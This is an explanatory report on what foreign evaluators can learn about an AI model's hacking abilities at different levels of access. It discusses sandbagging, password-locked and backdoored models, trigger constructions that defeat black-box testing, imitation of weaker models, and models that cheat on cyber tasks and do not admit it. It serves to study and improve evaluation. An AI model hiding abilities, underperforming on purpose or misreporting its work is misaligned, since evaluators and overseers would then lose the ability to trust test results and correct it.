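# What a foreign evaluator can conclude about an AI model from black-box, grey-box and white-box access

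## Levels of access and what a capability claim says

A capability evaluation is a set of tasks that testers give an AI model to find out what it can do. Companies evaluate their own models, and governments have begun to run evaluations too, because some abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, bear on national security. Governments also test foreign companies' models. In those cases, the evaluating state is the country running the tests, and the host state is the developer's country. What the evaluating state can learn depends on whether it can send the model questions, watch its internal computations, train it further, or hold a copy. Everything below assumes that the model under test is genuine and that the host state has not substituted a weaker one.

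Kimi K3, a large language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came out in July 2026. Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested its skill at computer attacks and a week later published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one test, ExploitBench, the model had to turn each of 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, into a working attack. The highest grade is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target. Kimi K3 reached that grade on none of the flaws, while the strongest models reached it on an average of 20.

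The zero on ExploitBench may mean that the model cannot write such attacks, or that the testers did not get it to. The second test by UK AISI and CAISI gives a reason for caution. It used a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where an attack takes 32 sequential steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average but finished all 32 in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate is one in ten, a tester who stops after five attempts has a 59% chance of seeing only failures. UK AISI and CAISI also call their results preliminary, and explain that the way Moonshot hosted the model restricted them to a selection of tests. Irregular, a commercial security evaluator, ran its own copy of the model on other suites. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* records a verified solve on a suite of multi-stage attacks where every publicly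 evaluated model had scored zero at the end of 2025, and no verified solve on a harder suite of real targets. An official in the evaluating state still has to judge which explanation of the ExploitBench result is right.

### What each level of access permits

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts access into levels. With black-box access, the evaluator writes inputs and sees outputs, sometimes including the reasoning that the model writes out before it answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inside. For example, a language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A grey-box evaluator may see the logarithms of these probabilities, called log-probabilities, or some activations, which are the numbers that the network computes internally while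 it processes an input.

White-box access is unrestricted. The evaluator has the weights (the numbers set in training that define the model), the activations, and the gradients, which measure how a small change in any of these numbers would change the output. The evaluator can also fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen data). Under remote white-box access, the evaluator runs its own code on all of this but cannot copy the weights. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access and classify it as grey-box access very close to white-box.

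The table summarizes their account of which techniques each level of access allows. An attack here is an input or internal change that testers design to make the system fail.

| Technique | Black-box | Grey-box (log-probabilities) | Remote white-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test sets and hand-written attacks | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Attacks carried over from another model, or found by search without gradients | yes | yes | yes | yes |
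| Attacks guided by log-probabilities | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Attacks guided by gradients | no | no | yes | yes |
| Attacks on the model's internal activations | no | no | yes | yes |
| Mechanistic interpretability (explaining behaviour from the internal computations) | no | no | yes | yes |
| Fine-tuning | no | no | yes | yes |
| Copying the weights | no | no | no | yes |

The last two columns differ in only one row. On this account, an evaluating state could in principle learn as much from a model that stays on the host's servers as from its own copy, although Casper and colleagues add that nobody has yet settled how to build an interface that is both flexible enough and secure. The grey column covers less than the definition of grey-box access because the table uses log-probabilities as its example. An evaluator who also received activations could do some of the interpretability work.

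A later paper, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), draws the line elsewhere. It places fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data under grey-box access, and only fine-tuning with a custom loss function (the formula that defines what training pushes the model towards) under white-box access. The difference matters because a model's failure at a task is much stronger evidence that it lacks the capability if the testers have also tried to train it to succeed. The term "grey-box" alone doesn't establish whether they could, so the sections below name fine-tuning explicitly wherever it is relevant.

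Charnock and colleagues' black-box level also gives evaluators more than its name suggests, including versions of the model from several points in training, the model's raw written reasoning, the ability to switch off the filters that screen inputs and outputs, and a helpful-only model, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. A state that tests a rival's model through the public service also has black-box access, but it usually gets none of these and is subject to the developer's safeguards and usage limits.

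*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024), which is about domestic regulation, argues that black-box access is the minimum an auditor needs and often the best value. It is inexpensive and exposes no trade secrets, and the same test works on any system. Its main advantage is that an auditor can firmly attribute findings to the system, because they are the system's own behaviour. The paper accepts that black-box audits have blind spots, and that auditors may need log-probabilities or other information to address them. Whether those blind spots matter depends on what the auditor wants to prove.

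### Lower bounds and upper bounds

A lower bound on a model's capability is a claim that the model can do at least a certain amount, such as "Kimi K3 can complete The Last Ones." An upper bound is a claim that it can do no more than a certain amount, such as "Kimi K3 cannot write a V8 exploit that runs arbitrary code."

The two claims have different logical forms. The lower bound holds if the model succeeds with at least one combination of prompt, tools, budget and further training, so a tester who finds one has proved it. Black-box access is enough to do this. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) accordingly treat a success as conclusive in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*.

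The tester must still establish exactly what the model succeeded at. The Last Ones has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers built in a path for the attacker, so UK AISI and CAISI limit their claim to small, weakly defended networks that the model has already entered. The tester must also check whether the model cheated by taking shortcuts that the task did not permit. When AISI examined this in its cyber evaluations in 2026, every model that it tested for cheating attempted it, and the models did not reliably admit it when asked. A pass is therefore weaker evidence without a record of what the model did.

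The upper bound holds only if every way of using the model fails, and testers only try some of them. If a model fails all of 41 tasks drawn independently from a larger pool, a tester can be 95% confident that its pass rate on that pool is below about 7%. But that figure applies only to the setup tested, with its tools and budget. Even 41,000 failures, which would push the figure close to zero, would not show what the model can do with better tools. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, calls a result reported without its setup "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

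Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show what it can do. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists some of the methods: prompts that encourage the model to plan, access to a command line or the internet, choosing the best of several answers, and a scaffold, which is software that leads the model through repeated steps. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test showed and what the same model could do with better elicitation, and it can be very large. Barnett and Thiergart describe a benchmark of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory flaw, on which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% in the original test. With a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71% with a single attempt at each and 100% with several attempts. AISI, working with Irregular, also found that recent models can make productive use of 10 to 50 times more tokens than typical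 evaluations allow, and that they solve some tasks for the first time with the extra tokens.

So an upper bound always rests on the premise that the testers came close to the most that anyone would get out of the model. According to *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024), either elicitation must have brought performance near the model's ceiling, or the evaluator must know how to extrapolate from the observed score to the ceiling, perhaps from the record of how elicitation has improved over time. The model must also not be underperforming on purpose. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which sets out how a developer might argue that its model is incapable of serious cyber-attacks, asks for documentation of the elicitation and an independent review of the transcripts. It accepts fine-tuning as supporting evidence but notes that better training examples might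 have produced a better score.

Barnett and Thiergart see no principled way to tell whether anyone has fully elicited a capability, and conclude that evaluations cannot set upper bounds at all. Yet they allow that testers could in principle rule out misuse of a particular model if they were better at elicitation than any attacker. That would also be an upper bound, relative to a given set of people. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* similarly distinguishes bounding what human users could get out of a model from bounding what the model might do when something in its deployment unlocks the behaviour.

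Between rival states, an upper bound on a model's capabilities has to cover what the host state's own people could get it to do. They may have the weights, a helpful-only version, the developer's engineers and as much time as they like. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that evaluators can match a determined state even in the ordinary case. A foreign evaluator with black-box access is trying to bound what someone with far better access could do, which is the main reason levels of access matter for upper bounds but hardly matter for lower ones.

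Someone also has to decide where the burden of proof lies. Cen and Alur describe an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the starting assumption works like a legal presumption that the other side has to overturn. If the official presumes that Kimi K3 cannot write the exploits, a score of zero out of 41 leaves that presumption in place. If the official presumes that it can, the same 41 failures in a single setup will probably not be enough to overturn the presumption.

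### Four reasons for a failed test

A model may fail a task because it is unable to do it, because it refuses, because the testers elicited its abilities poorly, or because it is sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming.

Refusal is usually the easiest cause of failure to recognise, because it leaves a trace in the transcript. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* examined 6,390 attempts by agents based on nine models at 71 hacking puzzles. One agent refused in 10% of its attempts, and another set off its provider's policy detector in 30%. A table of pass rates would count all of these as failures. When AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it got past occasional refusals simply by asking again a few times. Refusal is unlikely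 to explain Kimi K3's zero, since its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

Poor elicitation is harder to see. In the same 6,390 transcripts, several agents gave up early on difficult tasks, and around 30% of their messages declared the task unsolvable. The testers had told the agents to use a tool on every turn, but two did so less than half the time. These failures could reflect limits of the model or faults in the setup. METR (2024), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, separates "spurious" failures, which testers can easily fix, from "real" ones that have no obvious fix. This rule is sensible, but what counts as obvious depends on the tester, and the host state's engineers will know fixes that a foreign team does not. AISI acknowledges that its results for open-weight models probably understate their maximum capabilities slightly, because it did no elicitation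 specific to those models.

An evaluator can conclude that a model is unable to do a task only after excluding every other explanation for its failure, and may still not know which ability is missing. On The Last Ones, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell from the trajectory whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for that step or the ability to sustain a long plan.

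Sandbagging can come from the model itself or from a developer who trains the model to do badly on certain tests. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* points out that developers might do this whenever they gain from seeming to have a less capable system. A host state facing limits on its models would have that motive. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), a theoretical paper on the limits of evaluation, cites an experiment by van der Weij and colleagues in which fine-tuning made models imitate the whole capability profile of a weaker model. Transcripts from such a model could look like the weaker model's, and there are formal limits on how far queries alone can reveal the difference.

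Most of these authors propose fine-tuning as the remedy. *Safety case template for frontier AI* argues that a scheming model could resist training on the task only if its capability had jumped suddenly, which would be surprising given the trend across earlier models. Barnett and Thiergart accept this where humans can supply training examples, as they can for known software vulnerabilities, but there are no examples to train on for abilities beyond those of human experts. The joint assessment reports no check for sandbagging in Kimi K3, so the model's zero is compatible with three of the four explanations.

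### What information and time add

Charnock and colleagues separate access to the model from information about it and time to test it, which a host can also grant. Information mostly helps testers decide where to look. If they know which dual-use topics the training data covered, they can guess which abilities to test for. If they can read the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), they may discover that the model was told not to answer questions it seemed unable to answer. The developer's own test results can show that someone else got a higher score from the same model. Casper and colleagues note that fine-tuning needs settings that a developer may have spent weeks or months working out, so an evaluator allowed to fine-tune without them could easily do it badly. Information does not replace access, though. A hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour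 is very hard to find with queries alone, even for testers who have the full training data. A rival may also be unable to check what the host tells it.

More testing time mainly reduces the risk of poor elicitation. With three weeks or less, according to Charnock and colleagues, testers usually cannot build their own scaffolds or repeat runs that went wrong, so they rely on public benchmarks and basic prompting. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, though outside testers have often had far less. Deeper access can make up for some of the missing time, because log-probabilities give a steadier estimate from fewer samples. A host that will not show its model's internals could instead offer a longer test, which would help a great deal if the evaluator's tools were the problem, but much less if the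 developer had trained the model to fail.

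## Proofs about what queries can and cannot establish

A developer that wants its model to look weak can hide an ability so that it appears only when an input contains something testers are unlikely to send. How many queries a tester would need to find such an ability is partly a mathematical question, and several researchers have proved results about it. These results are easiest to follow starting from the case where nobody is hiding anything.

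### Counting failures

Suppose a model has an unknown probability p of completing a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. If p were larger than about 3/n, this chance would be below 5%, so a tester who has seen n failures and no successes can be 95% confident that p is no higher than about 3/n. (The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded from 2.996.) At that confidence level, the tester can conclude that the success rate is below about 3% after a hundred failures and below about 0.3% after a thousand.

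Like the earlier figure of 7% for 41 failed tasks, this bound applies only to the prompts and setup tested. Even there, a low success rate does not mean the model is unable to do the task. If p is 3/n, someone who makes another n attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. This matters for tasks such as writing an exploit, where an attacker can keep trying and see at once whether each attempt worked. To be 95% confident that an attacker with 100 attempts has no more than a 5% chance of success, a tester needs nearly 6,000 failures in a row.

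### Triggers that testers rarely hit

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026), a single-author preprint, considers a model that computes a hidden yes-or-no value for every input. The model behaves unsafely when the value is yes and otherwise answers exactly as a safe model would. The inputs that produce a yes, called triggers, make up a share of at most ε (epsilon) of the inputs in testing and at least δ (delta) in real use, where δ is larger than ε. In one of the paper's examples, testers hardly ever drive a self-driving car in snow, and a customer then drives it in a snowy region. The paper is about unsafe behaviour, but the same mathematics covers a concealed ability. In that case, the unsafe output is a working exploit, and the users are the host state's own staff, who know the trigger.

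If a trigger appears in a fraction ε of inputs, a tester who draws inputs at random needs 1/ε queries on average to hit it. To hit it with probability 1 − η, the tester needs m ≥ ln(1/η)/ε queries. If ε is one in a thousand, that is 2,996 queries for a 95% chance and 4,606 for a 99% chance. If ε is one in a million, a 95% chance takes about 3 million queries. This is the 3/n bound solved for n, with the trigger's frequency in place of the success rate.

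A tester may be able to afford three million short questions, but not three million attempts at a simulated intrusion such as The Last Ones. A trigger could also be much rarer than one in a million. If it were a password of ten random lower-case letters, a tester guessing at random would need about 420 trillion queries to have a 95% chance of finding it.

Srivastava next calculates a lower bound on the tester's error. Take a passive tester, who draws m inputs from a fixed distribution, and two models, one safe and one with a trigger. If each input has at most a probability ε of being a trigger, the tester draws no triggers with probability at least (1 − ε)^m. The two models then produce identical transcripts, and the tester can only guess which one is being tested. With any method, the expected error in the estimate of real-world risk is at least (δL/4)(1 − ε)^m for one of the two models.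 Here δ is how often the trigger is used in deployment, and L is the difference in harm between a triggered and an untriggered answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the host's staff always use the trigger (δ = 1), the ability is all or nothing (L = 1), and ε is one in a million. After 100,000 queries, the tester's estimate of how often the model succeeds in real use can still be wrong by about 0.23 on average, on the same scale.

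An adaptive tester can send any input and chooses each query based on earlier answers. Adapting helps if the triggers resemble one another or leave hints. Srivastava removes the hints by using a random hash function to pick the triggers. The function assigns every input a number between 0 and 1, and an input is a trigger if its number is below ε. The answers to earlier queries then give no information about the next one, so m queries find a trigger with probability at most mε, however the tester chooses them. In the example above, 100,000 queries have at most a 10% chance of finding a trigger.

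But the bound on the adaptive tester's error is far weaker, at (εL/4)(1 − mε), which is less than one in four million here. A trigger scattered at random over all inputs is as rare in use as in testing, so it helps the host little. A trigger can be rare in testing and common in use only if the users know something that the testers do not.

Cryptography can supply that secret. A trapdoor one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse without a secret, the trapdoor. In Srivastava's construction, each input has two parts, x and π, and it is a trigger if applying the function to π gives x. A tester who sends random pairs has practically no chance of finding a trigger. Somebody who holds the trapdoor can find a matching π for any x, and so turn any request into a trigger. If such functions exist, which cryptographers generally assume but nobody has proved, no tester with realistic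 computing power can tell this model from a safe one by queries alone.

The result also requires that the tester cannot compute the function in the easy direction. Otherwise, the tester could pick any π, compute the matching x and send the pair. The model has to contain the function to check its inputs, so a tester who had the weights and found that part of the network might be able to do this.

Srivastava also has a theorem in favour of internal access, but it proves less than it seems to. It assumes the tester has a probe, a small classifier that reads the hidden yes-or-no value from the model's internals. The number of samples needed then depends on the probe's accuracy instead of ε. By Srivastava's formula, a tester whose probe is right 95% of the time on both triggers and other inputs needs about 49,000 samples to estimate the risk to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If the probe is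 right 60% of the time, the tester needs about a million.

The tester has to know how accurate the probe is, and measuring that normally takes examples of triggers, which a foreign tester lacks. The theorem also assumes that the tester has samples from real use. A tester with these could run the model on them and count the unsafe answers, which would take only about 740 samples by the same standard inequality that Srivastava's proof uses. The advantage in the theorem therefore comes from the samples, not the probe. The posted proof still contains an earlier version of the formula alongside the author's correction, which suggests that the paper has not been carefully edited.

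### Backdoors that survive inspection

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues had already proved a related result in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), presented at FOCS, a leading theoretical computer science conference. They imagine a bank that pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company plants a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key alter a few digits of an application so that the classifier approves it.

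One of their constructions works on any classifier and uses a digital signature scheme, in which a secret key produces signatures and a public key checks them. The company adds a circuit to the network that reads part of each input as a message and part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the circuit takes over the output. Without the secret key, no efficient tester can find even one input on which the altered classifier and the original differ. This holds even for a tester who has the weights, because the network contains only the public key. In this respect the construction is stronger than Srivastava's, in which a tester who extracted the function from the model could build a trigger.

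However, Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the checking circuit from someone who inspects the network. An evaluator with the weights might recognise the circuit and try to remove it, even without finding a trigger. An evaluator limited to queries cannot do this.

They also prove a result about fine-tuning, the remedy most evaluators propose for sandbagging. Anyone can rewrite a neural network, at a similar size, so that it gives the same outputs but ordinary gradient-based training leaves every weight unchanged, whatever the training objective. If fine-tuning such a network failed to elicit an ability, that would be no evidence that the ability was absent. A model that training cannot change would look very odd, though, and an evaluator who could see the gradients would notice at once that they were all zero.

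Goldwasser and colleagues' other construction hides the backdoor from someone who has the complete weights and the training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a method in which the developer draws the weights of a network's single hidden layer at random and trains only the final layer. To plant the backdoor, the developer draws the random weights from a distribution with a secret pattern in it. Telling these weights from honestly drawn ones is as hard as the lattice problems that underlie much of post-quantum cryptography. Adding the secret key to any input flips the classifier's answer. They also describe a similar backdoor for a simple network with one hidden layer of ReLUs, a common type of unit, whose undetectability rests on a different unproved assumption.

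Neither network is much like a large language model, which has many layers, all adjusted during training. Goldwasser and colleagues call their result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training. Their result also concerns a classifier that flips between two answers it can already give. To hide an ability to write browser exploits, a host would have to conceal everything in the network that makes the ability possible, and the theorem doesn't cover that. The theorem does show that, under its assumptions, no efficient inspection method can find backdoors in every kind of network.

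Goldwasser and colleagues also suggest ways to neutralise a backdoor without finding it, such as adding random noise to every input so that small alterations lose their effect. This could protect the bank, but it would not help a foreign evaluator, who wants to know what the model can do when somebody uses the trigger.

A newer result limits how a developer could install a lock of cryptographic strength. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, another single-author preprint, studies backdoors that a model learns only through the labels on its training examples, which mark the inputs that are triggers. If the model learns to recognise triggers this way, anyone who repeats the training with equally many labelled examples also gets a working recogniser. A trigger rule that is too hard to learn from examples cannot be installed this way.

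Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the trigger rule depended on a single secret position in the input, the attacker's success at planting the rule and the defender's success at reconstructing it rose together. Both stayed at chance when reconstructing the rule required solving a problem that cryptographers regard as hard.

This proof is of limited use to a foreign evaluator. Kaneko's defender has the weights and labelled triggers, which the host would be unlikely to hand over. The proof also does not cover developers who write the lock directly into the weights, as Draguns and colleagues did in a 2024 construction that Kaneko cites. A host state can do that with its own model, but only deliberately, since ordinary training on examples would not produce such a lock.

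### Copying a weaker model

A host can defeat a test without a secret trigger. In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, also a single-author preprint, Ahmed Mahran argues that an able model could copy a weaker one. He describes a system by the inputs it can tell apart. If a model can tell apart every input that a weaker model can, it could in principle ignore any further differences and give the weaker model's answer to every input. The two models would then produce the same transcript on any possible test, so more queries or better graders would not distinguish them.

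A weaker model cannot imitate a stronger one. For example, a model that misreads every 8 as a 3 must respond to both in the same way, so it will fail any test that requires different answers for them. Behavioural tests can therefore show that a model has at least a certain ability, but they cannot rule out greater ability, because the model could be imitating a weaker one.

A failed test is not evidence of imitation, either. Mahran proves that a detector that treats failure as evidence of concealment would, with exhaustive testing, flag every genuinely weaker model and never flag one that matched the evaluator's expectations exactly. If Kimi K3 were perfectly imitating a model that cannot write browser exploits, its 41 failures on ExploitBench would look the same as that model's failures.

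The central claim, that a capable model can imitate a weaker one, is close to a truism, since a strong chess player can play badly. The formal treatment adds that the imitator must know how the weaker model behaves, including its particular mistakes, and be able to compute its answers. An evaluator who knows how honest weak models behave may detect an imperfect imitation, for example when a model fails easy tasks but solves much harder ones. Even then, the discrepancy shows only that the model is not the one it resembles, and some other honest model might have the same odd profile.

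Mahran's proof also applies only to an unmodified model. Fine-tuning a model or adding random noise to its weights produces a different model, which may no longer imitate anything. An evaluator with deeper access might therefore get past the result, and researchers have tested this by hiding a known ability in a model and trying to recover it. Reading the activations does not automatically get past it, because a probe that gives the same reading for two different internal states cannot show that the model treats them alike.

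### From worst cases to a particular rival

Barnett and Thiergart argue, without a theorem and without assuming that anyone is cheating, that evaluations cannot set upper bounds on a model's abilities. They note that better scaffolds have raised old scores, and they point to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a skill from material in its prompt. A model might have some of the skills that a dangerous task requires and learn the rest while working on it. It might even narrowly fail a test of every component and still complete the whole task, so separate failures do not show that the model is unable to do the task. This argument rests on plausibility and examples, and it cannot be used to estimate how large the unseen ability is. But it applies to every model, honest or not, whereas the theorems concern models that were built to deceive or that happen to act as if they were.

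In a companion paper, *Declare and Justify* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart recommend that regulators require developers to list and justify the assumptions behind any safety claim that rests on evaluations. An evaluating state could apply the same rule to its own reports. To conclude that a model lacks a capability because it failed a test, a report would have to assume that the host has installed no trigger, that the model is not imitating a weaker one, and that the host's engineers could not have elicited much better performance.

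The proofs do not establish how likely those assumptions are. Srivastava constructs models for the proof and states that the bounds do not imply that typical trained models behave this way. Mahran shows that imitation is possible but does not claim that any system will do it. When a company tests its own product, the chance of deliberate concealment may be small enough to ignore, but an evaluator should take the worst case more seriously when the host is a state with a motive to look weak.

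A motive to cheat doesn't prove that a host has cheated, and hiding an ability is difficult in practice. Everyone who uses the hidden ability needs the trigger, so the secret would be hard to keep in a product with many customers and much easier to keep in a model reserved for a few government users. The engineers who hid the ability would also have to keep quiet. The easiest way to cheat is probably to present a weaker model in place of the real one. If the evaluating state can rule that out, as the argument here assumes, a host that still wanted to cheat would be left with triggers, imitation or a refusal to cooperate.

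### What queries do establish

None of these proofs casts doubt on a capability that a model has demonstrated. If a model has written a working exploit under controlled conditions, that remains true even if it has a hidden trigger.

Cen and Alur make a broader case for queries by comparing them with the other things a developer might offer an auditor. The same training data, training procedure or architecture can produce many different models, depending on the other choices made in training. An auditor who receives only documents about these can check for obvious faults but cannot say how the finished system behaves, whereas queries test that system directly. A host state that offered a rival extensive documentation instead of queries would therefore be giving it less evidence about what the model can do.

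How much an evaluator can conclude from queries depends on whether the question is about a rate or a maximum. Cen and Alur discuss a New York City law that requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools. These audits compare how often a tool selects applicants from different groups. An auditor can estimate these rates by sampling, and Cen and Alur see no clear need for more than black-box access if the auditor has the right distribution of applicants. A foreign evaluator can also measure rates by sampling, for example how often a model solves tasks from a certain pool with a certain scaffold, and can compare them fairly with another model's rates in the same setup.

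Their framework also covers requirements on the worst output over a whole set of inputs. One bad output shows that a model violates such a requirement, but finding none does not confirm that the model meets it unless the sample covered every input or the auditor has grounds to assume something about the rest. Cen and Alur make the same point in statistical terms, writing that a test can give significant evidence against the starting assumption but never significant confirmation of it. The same limit applies to a claim that a rival's model cannot write an exploit, because that is a claim about the worst output the model could produce.

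Cen and Alur also write that black-box results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how a system would behave in practice. The trigger constructions show that this holds only if the inputs in practice resemble the test inputs. Cen and Alur acknowledge elsewhere that auditors still need ways to stop developers from passing an audit without meeting its purpose.

An auditor who chooses each query based on earlier answers will find real violations more often at the same rate of false alarms, although Srivastava's hash construction shows that this advantage can vanish in the worst case. Reusing test data in repeated audits invalidates the basic statistical guarantees, so an evaluating state that tests each new version of a rival's model should write fresh questions every time. If the model runs on the host's servers, the host may also have kept the old questions and trained the next version on them.

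## Experiments that hide a known capability and try to recover it

A proof can show that an ideal lock on a capability would defeat every tester, but not how well today's locks work. To find out, researchers hide a capability in a model and test which methods recover it. Because they know what the model can do, they can check each method's result against the right answer, which nobody can do for Kimi K3.

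### Hiding an ability on purpose

Van der Weij and colleagues introduced the term sandbagging for language models in *AI Sandbagging* (2024). They showed that instructions or fine-tuning can make a model do badly on chosen tests while its general performance stays about the same. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on scheming AI with earlier attempts to teach apes language, describes the experiment that used instructions. A system prompt told the model to answer wrongly if a correct answer might provide dangerous information, and the model then failed questions it answered readily under a control prompt.

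An instruction like this works only while the host state runs the model, because an evaluator who holds the weights writes the system prompt and can leave the instruction out. But concealment that a developer has trained into the weights remains no matter who runs the model.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models of about 7 billion parameters to perform well when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the hidden performance without the password. The main tasks were writing code, solving maths problems, explaining mistakes in code, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Later studies adopted this kind of test model.

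Many of these studies report the share of the gap between locked and unlocked performance that a method recovers. Suppose a model answers 5% of questions correctly without the password and 85% with it. A method that raises the locked model's score to 65% has recovered 60 of the 80 missing percentage points, or 75% of the gap.

Because researchers install these locks by ordinary training on examples, the experiments test weaker concealment than the proofs allow for.

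### What queries recovered

An evaluator with black-box access can put correctly answered examples in the prompt. If the service allows it, the evaluator can also begin the model's answer with a promise to answer correctly and let the model continue from there.

*The Elicitation Game* (2025), by Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, compared prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering, which pushes a model's activations in a chosen direction while it runs. It tested them on password-locked models and on a harder type called circuit-broken models, in which further training also scrambles the internal activations whenever the password is missing. According to the summary in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026), by Le, Tan and Williams-King, prompting and fine-tuning could both recover hidden answers to multiple-choice questions, but only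 fine-tuning recovered hidden coding ability, and activation steering failed.

*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on Mistral models of both types from that study. The table gives the percentage of questions that the models answered correctly without the password after each method, rather than the share of the gap. Random guessing among four options would score about 25%. "Base" models have not been trained to follow instructions, and "instruct" models have.

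| Method | Access needed | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator writes the start of the answer | black-box | 57 | 50 | 61 | 25 |
| Five correct examples in the prompt | black-box | 58 | 51 | 27 | 28 |
| Random noise added to the weights | grey-box | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning, all weights | grey-box | 28 | 18 | 58 | 29 |
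| Fine-tuning, small add-on only | grey-box | 39 | 21 | 55 | 34 |
| Trained changes to selected attention heads | remote white-box | 52 | 52 | 57 | 39 |

The access column lists fine-tuning as grey-box because a host can offer it as a service without revealing the weights, although some classifications count it as white-box.

On the password-locked models, the two prompting methods did better than fine-tuning. This is less surprising given that the people who build such models seldom try to make them resist prompting. Greenblatt and colleagues say their own models are poorly suited to testing prompting methods for this reason. On the circuit-broken instruct model, prompting did little better than guessing.

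Prompting was also unpredictable when Niyigaba and colleagues simply told larger models to answer wrongly. Five correct examples raised Alibaba's Qwen3-32B from 27% to 73% on MMLU, but lowered Mistral-24B from 24% to 16%. If a new prompt makes the score jump, the evaluator learns that the model was hiding something or that the earlier test was poor, but learns very little if the score doesn't move.

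### Fine-tuning on correct answers

In the original experiments, Greenblatt and colleagues often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks that require a long answer by fine-tuning the model on a single correct demonstration. MMLU, where each answer is one letter, took a few hundred demonstrations. They suggest that a single letter gives the model less to learn from than a complete program and is easier to memorise.

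Training on 512 demonstrations from one area of maths also unlocked the other areas, and training on either maths or code unlocked both, even when each had its own password. Unlocking spread less evenly between the subjects in MMLU.

Later work has mostly confirmed this for ordinary password locks. Le and colleagues locked eleven models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, so that they failed grade-school science questions without the password. Fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103% of the lost performance in every model, where a figure above 100% means the model did slightly better than it had with the password. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, which reports a contest between audit teams, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) recovered full performance from their sandbagging models with one correct demonstration.

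The table above conflicts with this, since full fine-tuning left the password-locked models at 28% and 18%. The demonstrations used for training probably explain the conflict. Niyigaba and colleagues took theirs from MMLU, but according to Le and colleagues, these models hide answers to WMDP, a test of knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Niyigaba and colleagues also used only four demonstrations in most of their fine-tuning runs. Greenblatt and colleagues had found that recovering performance on multiple-choice questions takes far more than that, and that training on a subject the developer never locked does little to unlock the subjects it did lock.

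Fine-tuning recovers the hidden skill in these models because the skill is still in the weights. One example cannot teach a model to program, so a large jump in performance after one example must come from an ability the model already had. Training only has to change when the model uses that ability. Developers also hide the skill by fine-tuning, which changes a model's existing circuits only slightly, according to earlier studies cited by Tice and colleagues. A little more training can undo a slight change.

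This explanation also suggests that fine-tuning should fail when, for example, the evaluator has no good demonstrations. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained on answers from Llama 7B, a weak model, the locked models overtook Llama 7B but often stayed far below their real level, however many answers they saw. They note that this weakens an evaluation in which Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous skills by training it on answers from an earlier Claude. The test could have missed any hidden abilities Claude 3 had beyond its predecessor's. For explaining mistakes in code, training on good reference answers still left the models far below their real level, probably because the hidden skill came from reinforcement learning and was better than the references.

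To test Kimi K3's score of zero on ExploitBench this way, the evaluating state would need working attacks on V8 as training examples. Its intelligence agencies may have some, but if the host state runs the fine-tuning service, it can read whatever the evaluator sends, and few agencies would hand a rival their unpublished exploits. Published exploits for older flaws are safer to send. They would probably work if the host had locked exploit-writing as a whole, but might not if it had locked something narrower.

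Fine-tuning can also cause false alarms. Taylor and colleagues found that it sometimes raised the scores of models that were hiding nothing. An improvement after training therefore shows that the earlier score was too low, but not that the host cheated. That distinction matters to an evaluator who means to accuse the host of cheating, but not to one who only wants to know how capable the model is.

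### Grading answers without demonstrations

Sometimes an evaluator cannot produce a correct answer but can recognise one. For example, an evaluator who cannot write a browser exploit may still be able to run one and see whether it takes over the browser. Reinforcement learning suits this case because it trains a model on its own attempts and rewards the successful ones.

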